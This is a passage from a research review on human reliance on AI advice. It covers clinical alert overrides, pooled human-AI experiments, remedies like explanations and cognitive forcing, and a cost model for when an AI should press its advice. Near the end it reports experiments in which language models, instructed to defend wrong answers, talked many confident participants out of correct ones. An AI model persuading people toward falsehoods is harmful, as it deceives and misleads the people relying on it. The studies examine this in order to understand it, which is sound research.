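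Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. A tenth of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs.

Masud and colleagues judged the alerts by checking whether the patient had already received the drug. The patient had in 70 percent of cases, and the researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52 and 70 percent of alerts. The lower figure is the better guide because it counts only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. In the other cases, the earlier dose might have caused the allergic reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients tolerated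 the drug, because the records show only that they received it.

On this evidence, at least half of the overrides were probably right, but that doesn't show that the prescribers used good judgment, because they overrode alerts at nearly the same rate regardless of the patient's history with the drug or the severity of the possible reaction. They overrode 98.9 percent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8 percent when there was no record of it, and 98.5 percent when the alert warned of a potentially life-threatening reaction.

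Studies in which experts judge overrides reach very different conclusions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug interactions. Doctors overrode about 80 percent of the alerts, and the share of overrides that researchers called inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. The studies probably differed in their standards as well as in their doctors. For example, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* distinguishes between alerts whose content is correct and alerts that matter for the particular patient. In the hospital it covers, most alerts were correct, but many didn't matter for the patient. An expert who checks only whether alerts are correct will therefore call many more overrides inappropriate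 than one who checks whether they matter for the patient.

Overrides look better when judged by harm to patients than by expert review. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) reviewed patients' charts and judged 45 percent of overrides appropriate and 55 percent inappropriate, but they found only about 5 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. Most inappropriate overrides therefore did no detectable harm. The experts' judgments are still meaningful, since Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of adverse drug events.

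Doctors also sometimes change their minds after overriding an alert. In the study that HealthExec describes, doctors initially overrode 82 percent of the alerts, but they changed or stopped 47 percent of the drugs in question within 24 hours. A researcher who counted only the initial responses would miss these later changes.

A newer system's alerts to pharmacists were right much more often. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital checked the same 213 past prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other had alerts from a language model. Two senior pharmacists who had not seen the results independently decided which prescriptions were inappropriate, and a third resolved their disagreements.

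The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 acceptable ones. The published accuracy figures imply that the junior pharmacists overrode 11 of the 77 alerts, 10 of them correctly. They accepted 61 of the 62 correct alerts and 5 of the 15 wrong ones. The AI may not have caused these 5 mistakes, since pharmacists working alone wrongly objected to 9 acceptable prescriptions.

The pharmacists distinguished correct alerts from wrong ones much better than people in the allergy study did. Each alert quoted the relevant part of the drug's official label, so a pharmacist could check it immediately. The pharmacists also saw fewer false alarms, and they were reviewing old prescriptions rather than treating patients. The share of wrong alerts they accepted is very uncertain because there were only 15 wrong alerts.

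### How the choice of referee affects the result

The next table shows how often the AI was right when it disagreed with a clinician, according to different referees. For prescriptions, the table compares the AI with pharmacists who worked alone, and it gives a range because Liu and colleagues don't report how often both objected to the same acceptable prescription.

| Disagreements about | Who or what settled them | AI right |
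|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT | One radiologist who saw both answers | under 1% |
| Fractures, radiologists without AI | One radiologist, without clinical information | 45% |
| Fractures, AI optional | The same radiologist | 53% |
| Chest X-rays of people with lung cancer | Later diagnosis | 71% |
| Prescriptions | Two senior pharmacists who had not seen the results | 71–82% |

The studies' tasks and tools differ too much for the method of settling disagreements to explain the whole range of results. LungIMPACT, however, used both expert review and later diagnosis on some of the same X-rays. Judged by later diagnosis, the AI was right about the 53 cancer patients whose X-rays it had called abnormal and the reporter had not. Yet Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few cases in which review found that the reporter had made a definite error. Both can be true if the X-rays gave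 a careful reader no good reason to suspect cancer, since a missed cancer counts as an error in review only if the reporter should have noticed it.

A later diagnosis has the advantage of not depending on either party's opinion of the X-ray, but those opinions often affect its timing. An abnormal report leads to more tests, while a patient with a normal report may wait until symptoms get worse. The trial included X-rays up to the end of December 2024 and followed patients until early June 2025, so some patients had little more than five months of follow-up. Half of the diagnosed cancers that only the AI had flagged took more than 106 days to diagnose, and half of those that neither side had flagged took more than 177 days. The trial probably ended before doctors found some of the cancers that reporters had missed, so the count of 53 may be too low.

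A referee's random mistakes pull the result towards an even split, while trust in the report makes the AI look worse than it is. Suppose the AI is right in 20 of 100 disagreements. A referee who judges each one independently and is right 87 percent of the time will side with the AI in about 28, because more of the mistakes will fall among the 80 cases where the AI is wrong than among the 20 where it is right. A referee who trusts the report, and overlooks half of the cases where the AI is right, will side with the AI in only 10.

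Using several referees who have not seen either answer, as the prescription study did, reduces both problems. But referees who review only disagreements still miss every mistake that the clinician and the AI share. LungIMPACT's reviewers worked from a list of disagreements, so they never saw the 33 cancers on X-rays that both sides had called normal.

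## Pooled results, and experiments that try to reduce both errors

A single experiment can give an unusual result because of its task, participants or AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

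On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

### What the effect sizes mean

The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also includes a slight correction for small samples. For example, in an experiment on beer reviews from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), unaided participants judged 82 percent of the reviews correctly, with a standard deviation of 9 points between participants. Those who saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89 percent correctly, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 7-point gain is nearly one standard deviation, so g is about 0.96.

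The 106 experiments produced 370 such effect sizes, because many had several conditions or measures. The pooled effect for people working with AI was +0.64 relative to people alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 relative to the better of the person or the AI (−0.39 to −0.07). If scores typically had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

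The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign of publication bias. The comparison with the better party showed no such sign. Individual results varied greatly, and very little of that variation was due to chance.

When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. The effect also differed between tasks that involved deciding between fixed options (−0.27) and tasks that involved creating content such as text or images (+0.19), although the second figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

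### Does the stronger party also judge advice better?

Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that the same research team studied, using the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
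|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation supports the suggestion for these two tasks. If errors were independent, the AI was right and the participant wrong on about 14 of every 100 bird images. Participants gained 9 percentage points, so they must have followed at least 65 percent of the right advice, even if they followed no wrong advice. If the hotel participants also followed 65 percent of the right advice, they must have followed about half of the wrong advice to end up at 69 percent.

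The whole pattern could arise without better judgment, though. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI followed 34 percent of its right advice and 20 percent of its wrong advice. The next table assumes that these rates stay constant and that people's errors are independent of the AI's.

| People alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the better party |
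|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 80.0% | 0.0 points |
| 70% | 80% | 75.4% | −4.6 points |
| 70% | 95% | 79.0% | −16.0 points |

People who behave the same way lose nothing when they are better than the AI but a lot when the AI is better, so reluctance to switch could explain much of the shortfall with strong AIs. It can't explain the gains when people were better, which require them to tell good advice from bad more reliably than these rates imply.

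### Why accuracy can't identify the error

The hotel participants' 69 percent accuracy could have come from very different mistakes. If the AI's and the person's errors were independent, only the AI would have been right on about 33 of every 100 reviews, and only the person on about 15. Participants could then have reached 69 percent by refusing right advice 19 times and never following wrong advice, or by refusing right advice only 4 times and following wrong advice all 15 times.

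The pooled effect of −0.23 is ambiguous in the same way, because it shows that the combinations fell short but not whether wrong switches or wrong refusals were the main cause. Mishra and colleagues point out that improvements are ambiguous too, because accuracy can rise when people get better at telling good advice from bad or simply when they accept more advice from a good AI.

A remedy therefore has to be judged by whether it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

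### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were older than today's chatbots and did not generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have suggested the shortfall was disappearing.

The shortfall hasn't disappeared with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The estimate of −0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most of the papers did not test the AI alone. Its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. Leaving out eight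 unusual experiments changes the estimate to −0.20.

AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. An agent built on a different company's model did the same and found no incorrect figures in its sample. These samples are small for an analysis of this size, but the agreement with the earlier, manual analysis makes a serious error less likely.

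The general pattern therefore seems to hold for newer systems, but the size of the shortfall in any one experiment may not. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so most of the models tested are weaker than current ones. As the last row of the table above shows, people who treat a much stronger AI's advice as they treated a weaker one's will gain more from it but also fall further behind it. People may learn to follow a stronger AI more often.

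An exploratory result suggests that combinations do better, relative to the stronger party alone, when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task than when both work on all of it. The studies weren't designed to test this, and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

### Whether feedback teaches people when to trust advice

It is hard for people to learn when an AI is reliable if nobody tells them whether its advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis with this in mind. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants the correct answers during the task.

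| | Effect without feedback | Effect with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 | 0.34 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 | 0.60 |

(The differences come from a model that averages over several assumptions, so they don't exactly match the other columns.) In the reanalysis, the probability that feedback goes with better results is 84 percent for all studies and 97 percent for studies with explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is.

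This evidence is weaker than the probabilities make it look. The figure for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that made it easier for people with AI help to beat both the AI and unaided people. Bansal and colleagues, for example, told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and their participants beat both. But they did so with or without explanations, and the researchers had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants, which made it easier to beat.

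Feedback may also teach people to follow an AI more often without teaching them when to trust it. In three studies with enough data to track participants over time, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. They could have done so by noticing that the AI was usually right and accepting more of all its advice, including the wrong advice. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians got feedback after every decision and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

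In practice, giving feedback requires someone to know the right answer soon after the decision. Courts and hospitals often learn it much later or never, so they may only be able to give feedback by training people on old cases with known answers.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to AI advice so that people can spot faulty reasoning. Bansal and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 participants in each condition. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

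The explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, participants were right 89 percent of the time without explanations and 88 percent with the most basic kind. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer made participants more willing to agree with the AI, so they were more accurate when it was right but less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

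The researchers also tried giving participants reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, which included most of its mistakes. Their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an AI's answer is easier than finding the right one.

Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, written explanations did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Shi and colleagues' raters corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestions and rationales. In the 2026 pooled analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its advice, but this could be because they accepted more of its advice, which was mostly good. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

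People sometimes value explanations without using them to judge the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that schedulers liked the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they spent time looking at them. Yet the schedulers accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. They also spent less time looking at the shift plan, where they might have found a mistake. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using explanations slightly less often when the AI was wrong (48 percent of the time) than when it was right (56 percent).

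An explanation is more useful if it makes a claim easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and that some explanations lead them to follow wrong advice less often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations had this effect only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

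Citations can meet that condition. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked each claim about a dataset to the steps and results behind it. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate. A general increase in trust would have raised both ratings, so the citations seem to have helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. But the two results come from separate experiments, which measured belief in a claim rather than a decision to follow advice. Showing the code behind a claim worked less well for incorrect claims, presumably because it was harder to read.

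### Making people think before they accept

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which means slowing people down, for example by delaying the AI's suggestion or having them give their own answer before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested such designs with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75 percent of cases and explained its suggestion.

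When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time. With cognitive forcing, which made participants think first, the share fell to 48 percent. Unaided participants found the right ingredient in 49 percent of these cases, compared with 8 percent of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 27 percent with forcing. Wrong advice therefore reduced the rate of right answers by about 84 percent when shown immediately and 45 percent with forcing.

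Overall accuracy was 56 percent with the ordinary design and 57 percent with forcing. These figures imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67 percent of the time with forcing. Forcing reduced accuracy on right advice much less than it raised accuracy on wrong advice, but right advice was three times as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

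The table below compares this result with two tests of explanations. The hotel figures cover only cases where exactly one party was right at first, while the others cover all cases, so changes within each row are more meaningful than differences between rows.

| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% → 39% | 28% → 31% | 1 → 8 points |
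| Written explanations, used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | 10 → 12 points |
| Cognitive forcing, meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 8 → 19 points |

By this measure, cognitive forcing improved discrimination, even though overall accuracy does not show it. It would have raised accuracy more if the AI had been wrong more often. Participants rated the system slightly more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64), and did not find the task any harder. The benefit may not be the same for everyone. When participants also had to choose the best replacement for the ingredient, forcing clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice only among those who enjoy thinking problems through.

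Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 people who had already answered each question themselves. The questions were law-school admission problems and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. One remedy was a disclaimer urging people to check the AI's answer, another highlighted the words the AI was least certain of, and the third gave the AI's reasoning without its answer.

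The remedies generally made people follow the AI's advice less often, whether it was wrong or right. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions, of which there were just two. Leaving out the AI's answer helped people keep their own right answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the AI's advice, since in some conditions it rose more after a wrong choice than after a right one.

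A more radical design gives people evidence but no recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's recommendation with or without additional information, and some could only explore the evidence for and against.

All the groups were about equally accurate and equally good at telling real themes from false ones. But participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 standard deviations lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those without AI.

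The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, wasn't necessarily harmful. Unaided participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold made them miss fewer real themes but accept more false ones. The experiment also measured how well people judged the words, not how well they judged the advice. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, two thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds for a bare recommendation, with no significant gain in accuracy. Participants who explored the evidence did improve most between the training and test rounds, which may mean that the extra effort would improve accuracy over a longer period.

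The independent tie-breaker that Berger and colleagues simulated avoids some of these problems, but it needs a second person.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence score shows people the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right about a case. This can improve discrimination only if the score is higher when the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores to make this true. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with the highest scores and on 18 of the other 25, so participants had good reason to look more closely at the second group.

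Participants who saw these scores did about as well as those who also saw explanations. No group saw the AI's recommendation without its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from the advice itself. Even so, the result is often taken as evidence that confidence scores work. The 2024 pooled analysis found no significant effect of displaying confidence.

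Confidence scores can also simply persuade people to follow the AI. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), displaying and explaining the AI's confidence raised the odds that participants followed its advice by about 36 percent overall. If they would otherwise have followed 60 percent of the advice, they would now follow about 67 percent. When the AI was wrong, the scores made people less likely to follow it if it was appropriately unsure, but more likely if it was overconfident.

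*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores were inflated. Inflated scores don't help people find the AI's mistakes, so decisions probably improved because people had been rejecting too much good advice. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which accurate confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real performance but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions of people and AI.

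People may also pay little attention to the scores, as the trivia teams studied by Gor and colleagues did. Of the three remedies that Bo and colleagues tested, highlighting individual words the model was unsure of had the least effect on reliance, and participants disliked it. Those words may not be in the claims most likely to be false.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI could also give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that people have fewer wrong recommendations to detect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to such a system. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement, and answered each question before the AI responded.

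One group received advice on every decision. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions saw the message "No advice available." But the researchers had chosen those two at random. The AI's confidence was no lower on them, so the experiment tests how people react to missing advice, not how well an AI can recognise its own mistakes.

The researchers then compared how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

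| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as knowledgeable about finance (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The 5-point drop among the less confident participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses probably isn't. Withholding advice mainly kept the self-described experts from losing interest. When their first answers were wrong, the experts who received constant advice accepted 57 percent of recommendations early on and 41 percent later, while acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent among the experts whose advice was sometimes withheld.

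Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment. Self-described experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, at 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. People's accuracy on their first answers did not predict who would respond well, so the effect seems to depend on how expert people feel.

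The experiment can't show whether participants got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the AI's advice was never wrong. Each question had two good answers, and the AI always recommended one of them. Experts became more willing to accept advice, and there is some evidence that this made their final answers more accurate, but they might also have accepted more wrong advice if the AI had given any. Withholding advice at random also deprived participants of recommendations that would have been right.

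An AI that withheld advice only when its confidence was low could do better. If the AI in the beer-review experiment had given no advice on the half of the reviews where it was less confident, 1 of its 25 remaining recommendations would have been wrong, instead of 8 of 50. People would have judged the other 25 reviews alone. If they followed all the advice they received, they would have beaten the AI's overall accuracy by getting more than 72 percent of those 25 right. Unaided participants were right on 82 percent of all the reviews, though they may have done worse on the ones where the AI was less confident.

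## From measured rates to the expected cost of each error

In most of the experiments described so far, an AI gave its advice once and the person then made a final decision. A designer could instead have the AI repeat its recommendation or argue for it when the person disagrees. This would correct some people who are wrong and mislead some who are right, so its value depends on how often each happens and how serious the error is in each case.

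### When pressing pays

Let B be the loss when a person stays wrong though the AI is right, and C the loss when a person is moved off a right answer. Let p be the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement, assuming that one of the two is. Suppose that pressing moves a share x of the people who are wrong and a share y of the people who are right, counting only those who would otherwise have kept their answers. Pressing pays when

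p × x × B > (1 − p) × y × C

which is the same as

C / B < [p / (1 − p)] × (x / y)

The right side is the break-even cost ratio. If it is 2, for example, pressing is worthwhile as long as moving someone off a right answer is less than twice as bad as leaving someone with a wrong one.

In Berger and colleagues' pooled answer-first data, only the AI was right in 21 of every 100 cases, and only the person was right in 13. If pressing moves equal fractions of both groups, x / y is 1 and the break-even ratio is 21 / 13, or about 1.6. This ratio illustrates the rule but is not a recommended setting, because the figures average ten datasets with different tasks and AI systems.

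The rule also leaves out the person's time. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) notes that people spend effort reconciling contradictory advice, so advice they are likely to reject is less worth giving. The gain from pressing therefore has to outweigh that effort too.

### Why five to one is not the break-even point

People in the pooled data made 13.9 wrong refusals and 2.6 wrong switches per 100 cases. This ratio of more than five to one is not enough to conclude that an AI should press its advice unless a wrong switch is over five times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

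That conclusion confuses total errors with marginal ones, meaning those that a change in the AI's behaviour would add or remove. The first advice already misled people in the 2.6 cases of wrong switches, so pressing again can't add to those errors. It could mislead people in the other 10.4 cases, where they have so far kept a right answer. If pressing again moves the same fraction of both groups, the break-even ratio after the advice is therefore 13.9 / 10.4, or about 1.3.

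Suppose a wrong switch costs three times as much as a wrong refusal. Wrong refusals then cost 13.9B per 100 cases and wrong switches cost 7.8B, so refusals are the larger problem. But if pressing people to take the AI's advice makes a tenth of those who kept their answers switch, the total cost rises, because this saves 1.4B in wrong refusals and adds 3.1B in wrong switches.

People took right advice 1.7 times as often as wrong advice when it was first given. If they responded to pressing just as selectively, the ratio would improve from 1.3 to about 2.3.

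### When people keep their answers after hearing the advice

In the pooled data, the AI was right in 62 percent of first disagreements and in 57 percent of those that remained after people saw the advice. The drop is small because people were only slightly more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. The next table shows the same calculation for three of the answer-first studies, again assuming that pressing moves equal fractions.

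| Study | AI right at first disagreement | AI right after people kept their answers | Break-even ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, ten datasets | 62% | 57% | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 77% | 75% | 3.4 → 3.1 |
| Skin lesions | 71% | 72% | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| Trivia teams | 90% | 42% | 8.9 → 0.7 |

Whether the dermatologists refused the advice had almost no relation to whether it was right, so the case for pressing them was as strong after they refused as when they first disagreed. The trivia teams had accepted nearly all the right advice, and most of the answers they still defended were correct, though this last figure is based on only 93 cases and each team had two AI advisors. An AI therefore has the least reason to press the people who are best at judging its advice, even if it was usually right when they first disagreed.

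Objections in ordinary chatbot conversations may also be weak evidence that the assistant is wrong. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined real conversations in which an assistant challenged something the user believed. Among users who replied, 19.3 percent pushed back when the challenge was correct and 23.8 percent when it was incorrect, as judged by a language model. If the assistant were right in 62 percent of such disagreements, it would still be right in about 57 percent of those where the user objected.

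That estimate depends on which model does the labelling. When a second model labelled a smaller sample, users pushed back against 14 percent of correct challenges and 27 percent of incorrect ones. By those labels, the assistant would be right in only about 46 percent of the disagreements where the user objected, so pressing its point would be worthwhile only if a wrong switch did less harm than a wrong refusal.

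### A more accurate AI

The AIs in the pooled data were right 77 percent of the time and the people 69 percent. The table shows what would happen with AIs of different accuracy, assuming that people stay as accurate as they were, are still right in 13 of every 23 cases the AI gets wrong, and respond to advice as before.

| AI accuracy | AI right at first disagreement | Break-even ratio | AI right after people kept their answers | Break-even ratio |
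|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 50% | 1.0 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 77% | 62% | 1.6 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 83% | 4.7 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 91% | 10.2 | 89% | 8.4 |

Improving the AI from 77 to 90 percent accuracy roughly triples the break-even ratio. The last two columns would change if people responded differently to a better AI. If they learned to accept most of its correct advice, as the trivia teams did, the AI would be wrong in a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

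This calculation requires the AI's accuracy in actual use. If researchers plant errors so that the AI is right in half of the disagreements, the break-even ratio at equal fractions is 1.0, even if the AI would be 95 percent accurate in practice. These experiments can still help estimate how far people move toward the AI's advice, although people may respond differently when errors are rare.

An average also hides differences between cases. An AI could press its answer only when it is especially likely to be right. To identify those cases, the designer needs to know how often the AI's confident answers are right when someone disagrees, not just how often they are right overall.

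### Unequal stakes

The two losses often depend on which answer the AI recommends. If it advises a radiologist to call an X-ray suspicious, B is the loss from a missed cancer and C is the loss from an unnecessary scan. If it advises calling the X-ray normal, the two losses are swapped. The loss from a missed cancer can include a delayed diagnosis, as in the LungIMPACT trial, where patients waited much longer for a diagnosis when only the AI had flagged their cancer.

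When pressing moves equal fractions of both groups, the rule can be written as a minimum probability:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a missed cancer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. The AI should then press for a scan if it is more than 2 percent likely to be right, but press for an all-clear only if it is more than 98 percent likely to be right. Using the same setting for how firmly the AI argues in both situations would be wrong in at least one of them.

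High stakes don't always justify pressing the disagreement, though, because the AI may very rarely be right. In the hypothetical split of the trial's disagreements used earlier, 53 of the 12,000 X-rays that only the AI flagged came from patients with cancer. Pressing for a scan for all of them would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were more than 225 times as bad as doing an unnecessary scan.

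### What happens when an AI argues its case

The main gap in the evidence is the effect of an advisor's insistence, because participants in most of these studies receive advice only once. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise describes most research on AI-assisted decisions as examining a single turn of advice, which the person accepts or overrides. Conversational systems can also answer objections and restate their position.

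*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when an AI presses its answer. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then received AI advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend, whether it was right or wrong.

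In one experiment with 420 students, some discussed each question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line message with its answer. For the last question, the researchers picked each participant's most confident correct answer, and the AI disagreed with it. Among those who saw only the message, 17 percent switched to the wrong answer, close to the 20 percent in the pooled data. Among those who had the conversation, 42 percent switched, more than in any of the earlier answer-first studies, even though they had been 95 percent confident on average.

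Answering first gave even less protection to people who were unsure. In another experiment, participants had little confidence in their answers to the last question. About nine in ten switched to the AI's answer, and they were no more likely to switch when it was right than when it was wrong.

To apply the cost rule, we need to know how far arguments move both groups. On the earlier questions in the 420-student experiment, participants who never learned the right answers changed their minds at these rates when the AI disagreed with them:

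| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line message | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Compared with the one-line message, conversation moved another 56 percent of people to a right answer and another 16 percent to a wrong one. That makes x / y about 3.5, which would raise the break-even ratio at first disagreement from 1.6 to 5.7. But each participant's assistant was either right on all of these earlier questions or wrong on all of them, so the difference may partly reflect the assistant's record in previous conversations.

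Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not have had this effect. They estimate that, among people who were 50 percent confident, the AI persuaded 83 percent when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. Among those who were 90 percent confident, the figures were 77 and 60 percent. With the pooled disagreement rates, the break-even ratio is about 1.6 for the first group and 2.1 for the second.

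An AI shouldn't necessarily press confident people harder, because they are often more likely to be right, as the trivia teams were. This lowers the chance that the AI is right when they disagree. The experiments mostly removed this link between confidence and accuracy by selecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Fluent arguments for wrong answers may be part of the problem. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent of people when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. Human advisors with the same instructions persuaded 65 and 33 percent. They changed fewer minds, but a larger share of the changes were improvements. Being right helped the human advisors more than it helped GPT-5, although this difference could be due to chance.

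Feedback gave people some protection against an assistant with a poor record. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked 21 percent of them out of a confident right answer, compared with 67 percent for one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 48 percent for the assistant that had been wrong and 38 percent for the one that had been right, and the difference was not statistically significant.

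These experiments still don't test insistence directly. Each conversation was about a new question, and the AI didn't return to it after the participant gave a final answer. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than short ones, but people who resist an argument may also keep talking longer, which could hide an effect of length. The AI was also instructed to defend wrong answers, and real mistakes may occur on different questions and come with different arguments.

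Other studies found that discussion can have little effect or even make people more careful. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed an incentivised donation decision with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Participants found the chatbot more convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may be harder to persuade about where to give money than about a physics puzzle because giving depends on their values.

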